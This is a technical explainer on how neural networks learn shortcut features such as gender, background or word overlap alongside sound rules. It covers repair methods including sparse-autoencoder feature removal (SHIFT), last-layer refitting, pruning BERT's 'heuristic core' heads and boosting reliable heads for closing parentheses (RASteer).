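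A shortcut like word overlap applies to much of the training data, so it would probably rank high in average curvature, and an edit like Merullo and colleagues' would keep it. The edit might even make the bias worse, because if the network had stored particular exceptions to the shortcut, they would lie in directions that few inputs use and would be among the first things the edit removed.

The efficiency argument also changes, because memorising becomes less efficient with every new example, while checking for shared words is as efficient for a million sentence pairs as for a thousand. If the shortcut gives the right answer for every pair, more data does not make it less efficient. If 1% of the pairs are conflict inputs, however, a network that relies on the shortcut has to store 10 exceptions for 1,000 pairs and 10,000 for a million, and at some point a sound rule should become more efficient.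 Varma and colleagues studied only memorising, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that more data helps against a biased shortcut only if it includes cases where the shortcut fails.

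## A job classifier that used gender as a shortcut

Training data sometimes include no cases where the shortcut fails. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such a dataset and trained a classifier on it. They then removed most of the classifier's reliance on the shortcut without showing it any counterexamples.

They used Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labeled by job and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every training example right by looking for "he" or "she". Researchers call gender a spurious feature in this case because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. The core feature is the information in the biography about the job itself. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors,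 male nurses and female nurses, so half of its examples were conflict inputs.

Marks and colleagues built the classifier by adding one linear layer to Pythia-70M, an existing language model with 70 million weights. They ran each biography through the model, took its internal state near the end of the network, averaged that over all the tokens, and fitted the new layer to the result. They left the language model unchanged, so the biased data could affect only how the new layer weighted information that the model already extracted from text.

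### Finding and removing the gender features

Their repair method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), relies on sparse autoencoders. These are extra networks that learn to rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

state ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b

Each feature has a fixed direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ, and b is a constant. On any one input, most features have a strength of zero. Marks and colleagues also track the remaining error, so the sum plus the error equals the original state. Their dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the state had dimensions.

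For each feature, the researchers estimated how much the classifier's error would change if they set the feature's strength to zero. This left a circuit of 67 features with large effects. They looked at the passages that activated each of these features most and at the words whose probabilities it changed. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the job, many because they responded to gendered names or pronouns. The relevant features included one for words related to nursing and one for passages about science and academia. SHIFT sets the irrelevant features to zero and can then refit the linear layer on the same biased data.

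The method needs no biographies of male nurses, because a person's judgement supplies what the data leave out. But it only works if that person can understand the units. Human raters gave the features that mattered most to this classifier an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons.

The table shows percentages on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender if "professor" stands for "man", so 50% means the answers don't depend on gender. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

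| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The keyword classifier uses only how similar a biography is to 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". For the neuron test, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the neurons that contributed most to gender. SHIFT didn't use that data, yet the neuron test still did much worse. When they used the balanced data to choose 55 features, profession accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with human judgement.

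Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns also determine the accuracy on each kind of input. If P is profession accuracy and G is gender accuracy, accuracy is P + G − 50 on agreement inputs and P − G + 50 on conflict inputs. The original classifier got 99.3% of agreement inputs and 24.5% of conflict inputs right. After SHIFT, it got 92.5% and 84.5% right, and after refitting, it got 95.1% and 91.1% right. The additive toy network changes in roughly the same way when it loses its shortcut, with accuracy rising a lot on conflict inputs and falling slightly on agreement inputs.

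One explanation for why refitting on biased data helps is that the classifier already had the valid cue but weighted it too low. Suppose that gender shifts the internal state by 3 units and the job by 1. Simple gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its signal, so the weights end up in a ratio of 3 to 1 and the contributions in a ratio of 9 to 1. The right answer leads by 9 + 1 = 10 when gender and job point to the same answer, and by 1 − 9 = −8 when they conflict. Setting gender to zero leaves a lead of 1 in both cases. Further training can then reduce the error only by giving the job more weight, which increases both leads.

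### Refitting the last layer of image classifiers

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, had found much the same in networks with every layer trained on biased data. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto backgrounds. Waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. A classifier trained on images like these got 73.8% right in its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier got 93.7%. Another classifier, trained only on images that fit the pattern, rose from 38.4% to 94%.

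These networks had already trained on a large general image collection, so they may have known about birds. But the researchers found similar results on other data without this earlier training. They also report that the scores for a Waterbirds image are close to the sum of the scores for its background alone and its bird alone. This is fairly direct evidence for the additive arrangement.

To repair a classifier, researchers replaced only its last layer, fitting the new one on a small set of examples in which every group was equally common.

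| Dataset and shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Toxic comments: group mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |
| Entailment: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works, so they fall when a classifier stops using the shortcut. The worst-group results were about as good as those of the best methods that retrain the whole network.

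Refitting the last layer can't recover something the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and labelled them by the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied only on the digit. A new last layer could still distinguish coats from dresses, but it was much worse at distinguishing cars from trucks, which are harder to learn. Refitting also did little to make a general image classifier rely on shape when an object's shape and texture conflicted. It classified by shape 21.4% of the time before refitting and 34.0% after, compared with 81.4% for a network trained from scratch on images without the usual textures.

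Networks can also discard key attributes before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. Fitting a classifier to selected features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

### Separate neurons for each feature

Refitting shows that a linear layer can separate the two features, but not that different neurons compute them. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, looked for this division among neurons in networks with 100 hidden neurons. One task was like Merrill and colleagues' product task, except that the label was the product of ten input values (the core feature) and matched the product of four others (the spurious feature) 90% of the time.

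The neurons split into two groups. Some learned the four spurious values early and kept responding to them, while others gradually came to respond to the ten core values. In image classifiers, Qiu and colleagues fitted one last layer to the core feature and another to the spurious feature, and found that few neurons had large weights in both layers. When the researchers refitted the classifier's last layer on balanced data, the weights on the spurious neurons shrank relative to those on the core neurons.

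The network learned the spurious product first, and this slowed its learning of the core feature. If a shortcut is right with probability λ, and the network assigns the shortcut's answer that same probability, the training signal for the core feature is multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, the network assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 90% of examples and 0.1 on the rest. The average remaining error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a network that guesses at random, so the signal is 0.36 times as strong. With λ = 0.99 it is about a twenty-fifth as strong, but the networks still learned the core feature eventually.

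The order in which a network learns the two features depends on the task. When Qiu and colleagues used functions that a network can learn one term at a time, the network learned both features together. Several popular repair methods stop training early and treat the network's errors at that point as the cases where the shortcut fails. These methods did badly on such tasks because the early network had already learned some of the core feature.

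A strong shortcut also stays in the network after the core feature is in place. Qiu and colleagues describe the loss as

loss = −λ log φ(c + s) − (1 − λ) log φ(c − s)

where c and s are the strengths of the core and spurious parts and φ turns a score into a probability. With λ = 0.9, the best value of s is 2.2 when c is zero. As c grows, the best s falls only to about 1.1, because a little extra confidence on 90% of the examples outweighs the loss on the other 10%. Ordinary training therefore has little reason to remove the shortcut even from a network that no longer needs it.

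The clean split between neurons is less surprising, though, because Qiu and colleagues placed the two features in different parts of the input. They acknowledge that real data may not separate the features so completely.

### Tests on larger models

The gender result also holds on larger models, but removing features accounts for less of the improvement. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights. Removing features brought gender accuracy close to 50% but raised profession accuracy only from 69.6% to 72.8%. Refitting the last layer then raised profession accuracy to 94.2% and worst-group accuracy from 43.7% to 92.4%. Information about the job must have remained after the ablation, but the old last layer used it poorly.

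The keyword classifier, which uses no sparse autoencoder, did nearly as well on this model, with 90.1% accuracy on profession. On the 9-billion-weight version it reached 94.7%, against 96.0% for SHIFT with refitting, and its accuracy on its worst group was slightly higher than SHIFT's. These results therefore support separability more strongly than they support using sparse autoencoders as the tool.

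Removing features can have side effects. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) describes an attempt to remove bias from a model's guesses about people's education. When the researchers chose which features to remove by their estimated effect on the output, the edited model guessed that every software developer had a bachelor's degree. Before the edit, it had guessed a master's for 12% of them. Choosing features by correlation instead preserved differences between professions.

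Marks and colleagues' training data were also an extreme case. Job vocabulary predicts profession so well that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) had to mislabel a quarter of its training examples before gender could compete as a predictor. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tested three methods for removing gender from a network's internal representation, using the full collection of 28 professions. The methods narrowed the gap in how often the network recognised men's and women's professions only from 14.2 points to between 12.1 and 13.3. Some of the gap may come from differences in how biographies describe men's and women's work, which deleting a gender signal wouldn't fix.

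Other researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced it, and *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, includes it as "spurious correlation removal". In the usual version, a program finds the features most useful for predicting gender and removes a fixed number of them. The score is

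(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

Marks and colleagues' result without refitting would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. Yin and colleagues' result on Gemma-2-2B would score 0.13 before refitting and 0.96 after. The benchmark doesn't refit, and its scores are mostly low. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one score rose from 0.26 with 10 features removed to 0.53 with 100, then fell to 0.34 with 500, presumably because removing that many features also removed useful information.

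Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that nobody should use this test to compare autoencoders. With 500 features removed, autoencoders scored lower as they trained. On artificial data where he knew the true features, better autoencoders got lower scores when the test removed many features. These problems don't affect Marks and colleagues' finding, which rests on the classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

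### When the cue is part of the reasoning

Gender was easy to remove because it isn't needed to identify someone's job. A reader can still tell whether a biography describes a nurse or a professor after every name and pronoun has been deleted.

Entailment is harder to repair in this way. It showed the smallest improvement in Kirichenko and colleagues' table, and even a leading method that retrains the whole network reached only 77.7% accuracy in the worst group. The shortcut was to answer "contradiction" when a sentence contained a word like "no" or "never". But negation often matters to the right answer, since "The doctor never slept" does contradict "The doctor slept". Someone applying SHIFT couldn't mark a negation feature as irrelevant, because the problem is how the network combines it with the rest of the sentence.

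The same is true of shared words. To judge the doctor-and-president pair, a network has to detect that both sentences mention the same two people. Refitting the last layer would help only if an earlier layer had already encoded who advised whom and that information had reached the last layer.

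## An entailment model that builds sound inference on word overlap

BERT, a language model from 2018, probably encodes who advised whom. McCoy and colleagues pointed out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that it does well on grammar tests that require telling a verb's subject from its object. But after they fine-tuned it on entailment (trained it further on that task), it scored 0% on swapped pairs like the doctor and the president.

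McCoy and colleagues attribute this largely to the training data, MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. In only 2,419 of these pairs does every word of the second sentence appear in the first, and in 2,158 of those the first sentence does entail the second. A network that always predicts entailment when the words overlap this way therefore gets 89% of those pairs right. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care", so a second shortcut about negation could handle those. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, their test set, to the training data, the retrained BERT did very well on HANS.

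Fine-tuning on MNLI alone can sometimes be enough for a model to get HANS conflict inputs right. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five passes through the data. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off early, while accuracy on some of the HANS conflict inputs started to rise much later. The finished model got 86.7% of swapped pairs right. Because the late rise looks a bit like grokking, they asked whether a sound subnetwork had outcompeted a shortcut subnetwork.

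### Pruning one model twelve times

To look for such subnetworks, they gave each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). An optimiser adjusted these numbers to keep the pruned network's predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushed the share of removed parts towards a target such as 50%. Then they rounded each number to 0 or 1 and replaced the output of every removed part with its average output. The model's weights never changed. They repeated the search with 12 random seeds for each target. No run removed a feed-forward layer, so the subnetworks differed only in which heads they kept.

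With 50% of the heads removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy varied widely on conflict inputs. In one type of conflict input, a clause follows "if", so "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't entail "The doctor resigned". The subnetworks' accuracy on this type ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. The subnetwork that did best on these pairs got only 19.5% of swapped pairs right, while another got 41.4% of the swapped pairs but 18.0% of the "if" pairs. No single subnetwork was the sound one, and each seemed to keep a different part of what the full model could do.

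With 70% removed, the subnetworks still got 74–76% of ordinary pairs right, but almost all the subnetworks failed nearly every conflict input. They also did slightly better than the full model on the HANS pairs where the shortcut works, as expected if they rely on shared words. An engineer who compressed this model and checked only its ordinary accuracy could lose most of its sound inference without noticing.

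### Nine heads in every subnetwork

If separate subnetworks had competed, as Merrill and colleagues found in their grokking networks, the sound and shortcut subnetworks should share few components. The model should also need fewer components once it generalises, as their networks did.

The first prediction failed because nine heads appeared in all 12 subnetworks at 50% and in all 12 at 70%. This is very unlikely to be chance. If each run at 70% had kept a random 30% of the 144 heads, the expected number surviving all 12 runs would be about 0.00008 (144 × 0.3¹²). Some overlap was likely anyway, since every search was optimized to match the same predictions. But if the model had contained two disjoint solutions that both worked on ordinary pairs, searches with different seeds could have found different ones.

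However, the test would not have detected a split inside BERT like the one between Merrill and colleagues' two subnetworks, which consisted of different neurons. Neurons belong to the feed-forward layers, which the pruning always kept whole.

To test the second prediction, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned snapshots from different points in training and looked for the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy stayed within 3 points of the snapshot's. On ordinary pairs, its size hardly changed during training. On conflict inputs, it rose steeply just as the model began to get them right, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Part of the rise comes from the measure, because as long as the model gets every conflict input wrong, a tiny subnetwork that also gets them all wrong counts as a match. But the size also rose on an equal mixture of ordinary pairs and conflict inputs, where a tiny subnetwork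 wouldn't count as a match.

The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks of the last snapshot before the model started to generalise, and the model seems to have added other heads to them afterwards. Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core.

*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) also suggests that BERT learns the shortcut very early. Before any training on entailment, BERT showed little bias, with 57.5% accuracy on HANS pairs where the shortcut works and 53.1% on those where it fails. After a few dozen training examples, those figures were 98.3% and 3.3%, while its accuracy on MNLI was still only 46.9%.

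### What happens when the core heads go

Four of the nine heads attend mainly from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other. Some of the rest attend to the previous or next word, or to the marker that separates the two sentences. The heads in higher layers are harder to interpret, and Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may gather information from the whole input.

Matching "doctor" with "doctor" helps both sound inference and the shortcut. If both depend on the same heads, removing those heads should damage sound inference too.

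To test this, the researchers removed core heads from the full model. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the preposition pairs, the noun after "by" or "near" changes roles, as in "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" and "The banker stopped the actor". The last column has pairs like "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" and "The tourists shouted".

| Removed | Ordinary pairs | Swap | Preposition | "If" | "Believed" |
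|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
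| The heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing one head in layer 4 nearly halves accuracy on swapped pairs. Removing it together with one head each from layers 2 and 3 reduces that accuracy from 86.7% to 3.6%, while ordinary accuracy falls by less than 3 points. The combined loss of 83.1 points on swaps is larger than the 75.8 points lost in total when each head is removed separately. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that heads outside the core rely on its output. The pattern reverses on the "if" pairs, where the combined loss is 12.9 points and the separate losses add up to 21.1.

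This rules out removing the shortcut by deleting the most obvious heads, those that appear in every shortcut-following subnetwork and visibly match repeated words. Deleting three of the nine leaves a model that accepts 96% of swapped pairs as entailments.

Two higher core heads, in layers 8 and 10, behave more like removable shortcuts, because the model gets some conflict inputs right more often without them. The largest gain is 8 points, on the "if" pairs. But removing either head lowers ordinary accuracy by about 2 points, and the gains may only mean that the model became more likely to answer "does not entail".

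It is less clear that the three lower heads are heuristic. In the layered toy network, setting the overlap detector to zero left a tie. BERT without its three heads still leans heavily towards "entails", which is closer to what happened when the toy network lost only its correction. Deleting the heads therefore does not remove the shortcut. Other heads or the feed-forward layers may still carry enough of the overlap signal to produce it, or the three heads may mostly serve the correction and appear in the sparse subnetworks because they also help with ordinary pairs.

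Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found the same dependence using a different method. They trained BERT models with methods that discourage shortcuts, then fitted a simple classifier to each model's internal state to detect whether the first sentence contained all the words of the second. The classifier was right 88.8% of the time for ordinary BERT and 93.6% of the time for one of the models that best resisted the shortcut. That model got 75.3% of the overlap conflict inputs right, against 38.9% for ordinary BERT. If it had unlearned word overlap, the classifier should have been less accurate on it than on ordinary BERT. The classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to reach the right answer.

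### Cutting at single weights

Removing individual weights might still separate functions that are mixed together within whole attention heads. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) searched for weights to remove from a fine-tuned BERT, using a training signal that penalised shortcut answers. HANS accuracy rose from 62.0% to 68.7%, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. The HANS improvement is modest, since always answering "entails" scores 50%.

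*A Win-win Deal* (2022) reports a much stronger result. Some subnetworks of a fine-tuned BERT, with between 20% and 70% of the model removed, got nearly 100% on HANS and stayed close to the full model on ordinary pairs. This is weaker evidence against the heuristic core than it appears, because the subnetworks probably learned at least part of the task during the search that found them. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of training a network, and the same search also found subnetworks with very high HANS accuracy in a BERT that had never been fine-tuned on entailment. Those subnetworks can't have been sound entailment mechanisms already present beneath a shortcut.

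Another option is to leave the components in place and change the training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose possible shortcuts as short programs, checked which ones BERT used, and rebalanced the training examples accordingly. This raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points.

### How far the result extends

All 24 of those subnetworks come from one fine-tuned BERT, and other fine-tuned copies can behave differently. In Mendelson and Belinkov's five runs of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on overlap conflict inputs averaged 38.9% with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. The pruning finds which heads matter, but nobody has traced how a later head turns matched words into a judgement about who advised whom.

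On a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, Bhaskar and colleagues found eight core heads, five of which were also core heads in the first task. This suggests that BERT already matches repeated words before fine-tuning. They found eleven core heads in RoBERTa, a similar model with better training. The effects in RoBERTa were smaller but mostly in the same direction, and the largest was a 19-point loss on preposition pairs.

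GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right, fits this pattern less well. It got more than 30% right on only one conflict type, the "if" pairs. Removing some of its core heads lowered accuracy on these by about 13 points, while removing others raised it by up to 10 points. Sparser subnetworks also did better on average, scoring 33.9% with 60% removed and 26.9% with 40% removed. Bhaskar and colleagues think GPT-2 may have shortcuts for answering "contradiction" as well as "entails", but they leave this open. They also warn against applying their results to models with 7 billion weights or more, which may learn to generalise differently.

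### Wrong answers in the middle of larger models

Some larger models do lean towards a wrong answer partway through and correct it later. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, a preprint by an independent researcher, studied 17 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The test uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a negation or who did what to whom, so that the right answer flips. At each layer, Deng applies the model's final readout to the unfinished internal state and computes

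margin = score of answer 1 − score of answer 2

difference = margin on prompt A − margin on prompt B

Suppose that answer 1 is right for prompt A and answer 2 for prompt B. At the last layer the margins might be +4 and −4, a difference of +8. At a middle layer they might be +0.5 and +1.5, a difference of −1. The state would then favour answer 1 for both prompts, but more strongly for the prompt where it is wrong. Deng calls a negative stretch like this a wrong-dip. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

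Applying the final readout to a middle layer can mislead, because the model never uses the readout there. Deng therefore also copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model then produced. In Llama-3-8B, the readout gave a dip of 0.72 and copying gave only 0.023, so copying is the safer guide. When measured by copying, dips in Qwen2.5-7B were about three times as large for prompts about who did what to whom as for prompts about negation. The prompts about who did what to whom are the closest match to the swapped pairs in HANS.

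If the late layers correct the answer, weakening them should bring the error back on prompts with large dips. Deng tested this by switching off the contribution of the last 15% of layers. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 29.3% of answers about who did what to whom changed in the third of pairs with the largest dips, compared with 3.4% in the third with the smallest. Storing the weights at very low precision, which damages every layer a little, produced errors unrelated to the size of the dip, which suggests that large dips don't simply mark the harder pairs.

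This is layering in the sense that a correction comes after an error, but it doesn't show that the correction uses the error, as later heads in BERT seem to use matched words. Switching off the late layers would give the same result if a separate late mechanism outweighed the early shortcut. Telling these apart would require removing the early shortcut and checking whether the model gets fewer answers right.

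Deng's training experiment comes closest to doing that. Deng fine-tuned models with an extra penalty on wrong leanings in the middle layers. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, this shrank the dip by 67%, while ordinary fine-tuning made it 2.8 times as large. Both methods gave 100% accuracy on new examples. So a model can reach the right answer without first leaning much toward a wrong one. But retraining may have built a new route to the answer, so the result gives little evidence about whether the old route depended on the lean.

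Not all models and tasks show a dip. Training models to follow instructions deepened the dip in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights but reduced it slightly in Llama-3-8B. In *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), four models answering short factual questions had only a weak trace of any answer in the first half to two thirds of their layers. The answer, whether right or wrong, then appeared at a single layer.

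Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the reverse order in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They gave six open models prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", which a model might wrongly complete with "frog". In the two models they examined most closely, attention in the middle layers built a representation of the negated idea, and attention heads in somewhat later layers promoted the wrong answer. Switching off attention from a chosen layer onwards raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. Accuracy on the versions without "not" was already close to its normal level by that layer, so this shortcut seems to be largely separable. The gain may be slightly overstated, because they report the best result over all layers.

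The two findings about negation conflict less than they seem to, and a single model could well show both. Deng's models answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly, so any lean toward the wrong answer midway through the network had to disappear by the output. Zhou and colleagues chose prompts that models get wrong about half the time, where a late push toward the wrong answer can decide the output.

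*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) also reports separable errors in multi-step reasoning problems. After setting some heads aside, it found almost no overlap between the heads behind correct predictions and those behind wrong ones. Switching off a single error head could correct a wrong step without disturbing answers that were already right. Removing a core head from BERT did not have this selective effect, except perhaps in the higher layers.

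## Reliable and unreliable components in closing parentheses

Removing BERT's core heads damaged its sound inference and left the shortcut in place. Rai and colleagues instead strengthened the reliable components and left the suspect ones alone. They studied how models close parentheses in code, a task where each prompt has one right answer. They concluded that the models already contained sound mechanisms and made errors when faulty mechanisms outweighed them.

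### Four sub-tasks and seven models

Each prompt ends partway through a line of Python, such as "print(str(str(454", and the model has to add the closing parentheses. All seven models treat one, two, three or four closing parentheses as a single token, so they can produce ")))" in one step. This gives four sub-tasks, whose correct tokens are ")", "))", ")))" and "))))". Rai and colleagues wrote one template for each sub-task and varied only the three-digit number. A model that starts with the wrong token, such as "))" when four parentheses are needed, hardly ever recovers.

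The models have between 124 million and about 7 billion weights. All of them got at least 99% of the prompts right when the answer was one or two marks. The table shows their accuracy on the harder sub-tasks, followed by the number of components that reached 70% accuracy on their own.

| Model | Three marks | Four marks | Heads in total | Heads at 70% on one sub-task | Heads at 70% on more than one | Neurons at 70% on more than one |
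|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 4 | 3 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 5 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 7 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 2 |

### Reading each component's vote

A component's vote can be thought of as the scores it would give on its own at the last token of the prompt. Rai and colleagues counted the vote as correct if the right closing token scored at least as high as the other three.

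A head that favoured ")))" on every input would get one sub-task completely right and the other three completely wrong, so high accuracy on a single sub-task doesn't show that a component responds to the prompt. The rule that a sound mechanism must reach 70% on more than one sub-task is therefore a good one, because a component that always favours the same answer can't meet it. Very few components meet it. Between 155 and 1,893 neurons per model reached 70% on one sub-task, but at most six did so on two, and none on three.

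GPT-2 XL never closed three parentheses correctly, yet one of its heads (layer 30, head 16) scored at least 70% on each of the sub-tasks with one, two and three closing parentheses. That head attends mainly to an opening parenthesis that still needs closing.

In CodeLlama, a single head (layer 30, head 0) was almost 100% accurate on all four sub-tasks, while the whole model averaged 96%. This comparison slightly favors the head, because the head had to rank only four tokens, while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary.

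The head is also less independent than its score suggests. It attends mainly to the first function name, "print". In these models a token's state can include information only from that token and earlier ones, so the state at "print" can't record how many parentheses follow. The head must get the number from the other tokens it attends to, or from how it divides its attention between tokens, and both depend on what earlier components have computed. Its accuracy shows that the right answer is available by layer 30, but doesn't show that this head computes it.

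### Noisy promotion

A neuron is more limited than an attention head because the input can change only the size and sign of its output vector. Rai and colleagues describe a CodeLlama neuron (layer 19, neuron 11) whose vector promotes ")))" and "))))" and suppresses ")". On prompts that need one closing parenthesis, the neuron's coefficient averages −1.04, which reverses the vector and promotes ")". On prompts that need four, the coefficient averages 1.29.

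Suppose the vector's scores for the four tokens are −2, 0, 1.5 and 1.8. (The coefficients are real, but these scores are only an illustration.)

| Prompt needs | Coefficient | ")" | "))" | ")))" | "))))" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | −1.04 | 2.08 | 0 | −1.56 | −1.87 |
| Four marks | 1.29 | −2.58 | 0 | 1.94 | 2.32 |

The neuron is right both times, but on the second prompt it promotes ")))" nearly as much as the right answer, which Rai and colleagues call noisy promotion. On a prompt that needs three marks, the neuron will be wrong whatever its coefficient, because ")))" has neither the highest nor the lowest score in its vector. For the same reason, no neuron can be right on more than two of the sub-tasks.

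To find out how common noisy promotion is, Rai and colleagues measured promotion separately from ranking. They counted a component as promoting a token if its score for that token was at least half its highest score for any token. Recall is how often a component promotes a token when that token is correct. Precision is the share of the component's promotions of that token that are correct. Half of the prompts in each test needed the token, so a component that always promoted it would have 100% recall and 50% precision. A few components had high recall, but none had high precision.

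Many noisy components can together produce the right answer if their errors fall on different tokens. If three components each add 1 to "))))" and 1 to a different wrong token, the right token gets a total of 3 and each wrong token gets 1. But if all three add 1 to "))))" and 1.1 to ")))", the wrong token wins by 3.3 to 3.

### Boosting the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues' repair method, RASteer, strengthens the most reliable components:

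1. Rank the components by the number of sub-tasks on which they reach 70% accuracy.
2. Order the components that tie by how well they promote the right tokens. The best measure for this was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high.
3. Take the top *k* components from the list.
4. Multiply their outputs by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on a separate set of prompts, and run the model as usual.

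The method boosts the same components on every prompt and at every token, because in practice nobody would know in advance how many closing parentheses a line needs.

Boosting ten attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both of the harder sub-tasks, and five heads were enough for the sub-task with three closing parentheses. With 60 heads boosted, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Boosting neurons helped much less, and in GPT-2 XL boosting 60 of them had no effect on the three-parenthesis prompts.

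The repair did little harm to performance on other coding tasks. Rai and colleagues boosted 20 heads and tested three models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. CodeLlama's score went from 30.5% to 29.9% (one fewer problem solved), Pythia's from 10.4% to 11.0% (one more), and Llama2's from 11.6% to 17.1% (nine more). Boosting up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5 points. The researchers couldn't run this check on the GPT-2 models, which solve none of the problems.

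They also tried the method on arithmetic with two numbers, boosting 30 heads. Pythia's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication and from 19.9% to 34.8% on division, but only from 0% to 2.5% on subtraction. GPT-2 XL improved only on division, by 4 points, and Llama3-8b gained between 0.1 and 6 points. These gains are all much smaller than the jump from 0% to 100%. If models do arithmetic with many partial rules, as Nikankin and colleagues found, there may be no generally reliable head to boost.

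### Results that complicate the account

Rai and colleagues compared RASteer with a second ranking, based on how much each head mattered in activation patching. Boosting the top heads in this ranking worked about as well in the models with more than a billion weights, but failed in the smaller ones. (Patching starts from a correct answer, so they couldn't use it on sub-tasks that a model always fails.)

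The two methods often chose different heads. In Pythia, the small sets they needed shared one head. Boosting that head alone had no effect, but boosting the other four from either list raised accuracy on four marks to about 100%. Rai and colleagues take this as a sign that the model contains redundant useful mechanisms. However, Pythia already got 83% of these prompts right, so a modest push towards the right answer from almost any source might have been enough. The evidence would be stronger if two separate sets of heads could each repair GPT-2 XL, which started at 0%.

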